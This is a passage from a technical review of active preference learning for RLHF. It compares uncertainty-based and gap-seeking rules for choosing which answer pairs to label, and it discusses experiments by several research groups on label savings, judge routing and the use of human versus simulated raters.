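| Two answers that might each be the best (double Thompson sampling) | A and B |
| Widest range of possible preference probabilities (infomax) | C and D |
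| Largest gap that the ranges allow | A and D |

The chance that C beats D could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.98, so a vote between them would resolve the most uncertainty, but about two answers that nobody wants. The chance that A beats D is between 0.987 and 0.997, so people would almost certainly choose A.

Researchers disagree about which of these pairs are worth labelling. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends pairs with small reward differences, arguing that they are the most ambiguous. Ranking pairs by average entropy also favours near-ties, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns against this method because it selects the comparisons where raters' answers are expected to be most random.

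A calculation helps to reconcile them. Suppose two answers differ by t units of a single feature, and each unit adds 1 to the reward. In the Laplace formula, one vote adds t²σ′(t) to the precision of that feature's weight:

| Reward gap t | Chance that the better answer wins | Precision added by one vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

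Labeling a near-tie between two nearly identical answers is therefore almost useless, and the most informative reward gap is the one at which raters agree about 92% of the time. But a near-tie is valuable when the answers differ a lot in ways that cancel out. For example, if one is more accurate and the other is clearer, the vote shows how raters weigh accuracy against clarity.

### A tenfold saving with a simulated rater

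Asghari and colleagues reported the largest reduction in labels, training a Gemma policy with 9 billion parameters. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 answers, and 100 small heads with fixed priors scored them all. The software chose the pair whose preference probability varied most across the heads, and a simulated rater built on Gemini 1.5 Pro labeled it. To measure success, the same rater compared the trained policy's answers with those of the starting policy on 1,000 new prompts.

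With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched the win rate of offline training with 200,000. Two changes contributed to the gain, and the experiment had four versions that help to separate them:

| Version | When the policy learns from new labels | Which answers the rater compares |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | After all the labels | Two random answers from the starting policy |
| Periodic | After every 400 batches | Two random answers from the latest policy |
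| Online | After every batch of 64 | Two random answers out of 16 |
| Information-directed | After every batch of 64 | The pair with the largest variance out of 16 |

The last two rows differ mainly in their use of uncertainty. The information-directed version also has a larger main head, but Asghari and colleagues found that a larger head did not help the other versions. They conclude that online updating and uncertainty each bring large gains, but the tenfold figure compares the last row with the first, and they give no separate figure for uncertainty.

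Online updating had other advantages over the offline version. It added a small positive number, called an "affirmative nudge", to each training signal, which prevented the sudden collapse that Asghari and colleagues saw in earlier online methods. It also trained the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 answers, while the offline version used random pairs. The whole saving therefore shouldn't be credited to the 100 heads.

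The heads may help partly by avoiding pairs of nearly identical answers, on which a random choice would waste some labels. For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, the pair with the smallest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The pair with the largest was "positive" and "Neutral." But these examples came from the heads before they were trained on any labels, when all their disagreement was due to random weights. At that stage, picking the two answers with the most distant embeddings might have worked nearly as well, and the experiment did not include that baseline.

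The paper's 1,000-fold figure is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

to the win rates, where n is the number of labels and a and b are fitted constants. They then projected that 1 million labels with their method would match 1 billion offline labels. The longest runs had about 200,000 labels, so the offline curve extends 5,000 times beyond the data.

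The projection is also sensitive to small errors in b. The tenfold gain at 20,000 labels and the 1,000-fold gain at 1 million together imply that b is about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for offline training. If the ratio were 1.8, the projected gain would be about 230-fold.

Every prompt in this experiment led to one request for a comparison. Uncertainty determined which pair the rater saw, but not whether to ask, so the results provide no evidence about what uncertainty threshold should trigger a request. Asghari and colleagues leave the choice of prompts to future work.

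### When the most uncertain pairs made poor training data

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider et al., 2026) compared nine rules for choosing which pair of answers to label, using about 60,000 prompts, and found that choosing the most uncertain pair could be worse than choosing at random. Thirty open-weight models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters each answered every prompt. Twenty small heads on a frozen 4-billion-parameter Skywork reward model estimated each answer's reward and uncertainty.

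The language model Qwen3-235B-A22B supplied the labels. It rated each answer from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the answer with the higher average counted as preferred.

The researchers used each rule's labeled pairs in two ways. They trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on them with DPO, and separately trained a new reward model. These are the improvements over the starting model, with the policy's score averaged over four benchmarks and the reward model tested on RewardBench 2:

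| Selection rule | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Infomax (most uncertain pair) | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Best and worst of all 30 answers, after rating every one | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| Qwen3 32B's answer preferred to Qwen3 0.6B's, no labels | +0.137 | +0.100 |

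The researchers treat differences below 0.008 for the policy and 0.02 for the reward model as noise. By that standard, infomax produced a worse policy than random choice did and a reward model of about the same quality. Double Thompson sampling, which did best in Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiment, produced a worse policy and a worse reward model than random choice did.

The two rules that did well select pairs of answers that may differ widely in quality. Double reversed Thompson sampling draws a random reward for each answer from within its range and takes the answer with the highest draw, then draws again and takes the answer with the lowest. DeltaUCB takes the pair with the largest gap that the ranges allow, as in the four-answer example. With 5,000 to 10,000 labeled pairs, both rules produced better policies than random choice did with 60,000. The biggest improvements were on AlpacaEval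 2, a test of open-ended chat, but both rules also beat random choice on average across the other three benchmarks, with gains of 0.083 for double reversed Thompson sampling and 0.067 for DeltaUCB, compared with 0.036 for random pairs and 0.016 for infomax.

It isn't clear how much the uncertainty estimate contributed to this success. The method in the last row of the table had the highest average policy score. It assumes that the larger model's answer is better and uses neither labels nor an uncertainty estimate. Without AlpacaEval 2, its average gain was 0.077, slightly behind double reversed Thompson sampling but ahead of DeltaUCB. None of the rules tested chose the largest gap in predicted reward while ignoring uncertainty.

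The advantage for reward models is less certain than it appears in the table. When the researchers repeated the two gap-seeking rules with five random seeds each, the average reward-model gains were 0.277 and 0.282, almost the same as for random pairs. The policy gains were still well above random, at 0.114 and 0.101. The repeats may have used different settings, because the researchers had tuned the uncertainty-based rules separately for policies and reward models on these same benchmarks. Choosing pairs also saved less labeling for reward models, which needed about 40,000 chosen pairs to match the full dataset.

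### Why the two studies may disagree

The most likely explanation is that the labels had different uses. DPO makes the policy more likely to write the preferred answer in each pair, so that answer has to be good. Infomax mostly picked answers from small, older models, whose quality is erratic and therefore hard to predict:

| Selection rule | Average rating of preferred answer | Average rating of rejected answer |
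|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 4.52 | 3.56 |
| Infomax | 3.67 | 3.16 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.86 | 4.58 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 4.75 | 1.97 |

Infomax therefore trained the policy to imitate mediocre answers. Double Thompson sampling paired two strong answers, which left little contrast to learn from.

In Asghari and colleagues' experiment, the labels trained a reward model, which could then score other answers. All 16 candidates also came from the current policy, so even the most uncertain pair was unlikely to be much worse than the policy's usual answers. In the reward-model column of *ActiveUltraFeedback*, infomax did at least as well as random choice, which fits this explanation.

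The two studies also measured uncertainty differently. Asghari and colleagues had each head score both answers, then computed the variance of the resulting probabilities. Melikidze and colleagues computed a range for each answer separately, then combined the two, as *RewardUQ* does, so their ranking may reflect some of the false uncertainty that arbitrary constants create.

Other differences could matter too. Asghari and colleagues kept training the backbone, while Melikidze and colleagues froze theirs. Asghari and colleagues also tested their policy with the same simulated rater that had labeled the training pairs, which favours any method that learns that rater's preferences quickly. Neither study varied these factors one at a time.

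### Experiments with little gain over random choice

Looking for large gaps seems to work only when the candidates vary widely. Melikidze and colleagues found that restricting the pool to the 15 largest models made the policy much worse, while a pool of the five largest and five smallest did about as well as the full pool of 30.

That may help explain a negative result from Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. All their candidate answers came from the policy in training, which had between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters. Their selection rule first chose the prompts where the policy's answers had the lowest average log-probability, then the pairs with the largest gap in DPO's implicit reward. Reward models and models from the GPT-5 family labeled the pairs.

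For Qwen3-1.7B, the rule did no better than random selection when a strong reward model labeled the pairs, and worse when GPT-5-mini labeled them. Each cycle of selecting and training also took about 20 times as long. The rule did help with Gemma-2B. Random selection sometimes made the policy collapse, and accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 10 to 12 points under two of the judges, but accuracy hardly changed with the rule.

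This is good evidence against that particular rule, but only weak evidence against choosing comparisons by epistemic uncertainty, because neither step of the rule measures it. A policy can spread its probability over many answers because the prompt allows many good ones, and the second step uses the reward gap from only one model. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one rule.

Some other studies also found small effects or none. *LEMUR* (2026), which trains simulated robots from preferences between clips of movement, found only a modest gain from choosing the most uncertain pairs out of ten times as many candidates. Clip length mattered much more. Gleave and Irving's full ensembles gave no significant gain on summaries.

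### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

Xu and colleagues tested a threshold on the uncertainty estimate for deciding whether to consult a second model at all. They trained a pairwise reward model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,766 human comparisons. When its uncertainty about a pair was above the threshold, the software sent the pair to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, and used that model's verdict instead of the reward model's. As a baseline, they sent DeepSeek-R1 the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

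They used two benchmarks. RM-Bench is the harder one, because it tests whether a model notices subtle errors when the style of the answers points the other way. The table shows accuracy after combining the two models' verdicts:

| Benchmark | Share of pairs sent | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | None | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
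| RewardBench | All | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| RM-Bench | All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, sending 9.2% of the pairs to DeepSeek-R1 captured 38% of the improvement it could provide. On RM-Bench, sending 10.7% captured only 18%, which means the uncertainty estimate was below the threshold for many of the reward model's errors. Reserving some labels for randomly chosen pairs would help reveal these confident errors.

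The uncertainty scores were also consistently higher on the two benchmarks than on the dataset the training comparisons came from, including its held-out part. This was true even among pairs with similar predicted reward differences, so the scores contained information that a margin rule would miss.

Uncertain pairs took the judge longer, probably because they were harder. Sending 9.2% of the RewardBench pairs to the judge took 245 seconds with the uncertainty rule and 208 with random choice. The rule was still worth using, since random choice needed 541 seconds to reach a similar accuracy of 89.1%. On RM-Bench, with 26.7% of the pairs sent, the uncertainty rule was 3.1 points more accurate than random choice for the same number of calls, but only about 1.8 points more accurate for the same running time. Human raters may also slow down on difficult pairs, and so label fewer uncertain pairs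 than random ones in the same number of hours.

The effect on policies was small. Xu and colleagues trained a policy on 19,456 prompts, with four answers to each. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, its win rate against an older GPT-4 model was 29.8% when DeepSeek-R1 judged the most uncertain 18% of pairs, 28.5% when it judged a similar number of random pairs, and 28.1% without the judge. The confidence intervals extend about two points either way, so these differences could be due to chance. Two other runs with random pairs did worse than the run without the judge, which also suggests a lot of noise. On two more benchmarks, the uncertainty rule mostly did better, but by small amounts.

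Xu and colleagues never retrained the reward model on DeepSeek-R1's verdicts. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that an uncertainty threshold can find errors, but it doesn't show that labeling uncertain pairs improves a reward model more than labeling random ones. They suggest sending the most uncertain pairs to human annotators as future work.

### Uncertainty and real human raters

Very few documented systems have used an uncertainty estimate to request new labels from people. The best-known example is also one of the oldest. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. Cercola and colleagues describe its use of ensemble disagreement as the original way of choosing comparisons in RLHF. More recent work on language models has mostly replaced the people:

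| Study | Who labeled the chosen pairs | What the estimate determined |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Contractors, and the researchers for some tasks | Which pairs of video clips to compare |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | A reward model built on Gemini Pro | Which two of 100 answers to compare |
| Mehta and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Which prompts and answers to compare |
| Cercola and colleagues | PairRM, a public reward model | Which answers to compare |
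| Xu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | Whether to ask |
| Asghari and colleagues | A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro | Which two of 16 answers to compare |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Qwen3-235B-A22B | Which two of 30 answers to compare |

Christiano and colleagues ran three processes at the same time. The agent acted and learned from the predicted reward, people compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long, and the software refitted the reward model to their choices. To choose which pairs to show people, the software drew ten times as many as it needed and kept those for which the predictions of three reward networks varied most. People could also mark two clips as equally good, or skip a pair they couldn't compare.

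The contractors took three to five seconds per comparison. Agents trained with 700 human labels per robot task nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Results were more mixed on Atari games, which took 5,500 labels. The researchers themselves taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, in less than an hour.

These results show that people can work inside such a loop, but they do not show that choosing comparisons by uncertainty made people's labels more useful. Christiano and colleagues compared their uncertainty rule with random choice only on synthetic labels computed from the true reward, and in some tasks the rule made performance worse. They call the rule a crude approximation, and three networks are too few to estimate a variance well. Their networks were also much smaller than a language model.

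Two later studies used the estimate to select from labels that people had already provided. Gleave and Irving drew on an existing archive of comparisons. Shin and colleagues collected 100 comparisons of maze runs from each of six volunteers in advance, because they couldn't retrain the ensemble fast enough between questions. They then compared 15 labels chosen by ensemble disagreement with 15 chosen at random. Choosing by disagreement led to slightly worse policies than random choice when the pool held one volunteer's 100 labels, but slightly better ones when it held all 600. The researchers suggest that selection can help more with a larger pool, which is plausible, but the differences were small.

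There seems to be no well-documented public case of developers using a large language model's reward model to choose comparisons for live human raters and measuring the saving against random choice. Companies may do this without publishing the results. So far, all the large savings come from simulated raters, which answer immediately, never tire and apply the same standard to every pair.

With human raters, labels can arrive days after the software requests them, by which time the reward model may have learned enough from other labels to make some of the requests pointless. A simple remedy is to recompute each queued pair's uncertainty just before a rater sees it. Raters also work at uneven speeds. Christiano and colleagues suspected that this had concentrated too many labels on a narrow range of game situations, which may be one reason human labels were often less effective than synthetic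 ones on the Atari games.

Raters also differ in skill. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes methods that choose the comparison and the rater together. For example, if a reward model's uncertainty about a legal answer comes from whether the law it cites is real, one label from a lawyer may be more useful than ten from people who can't check.
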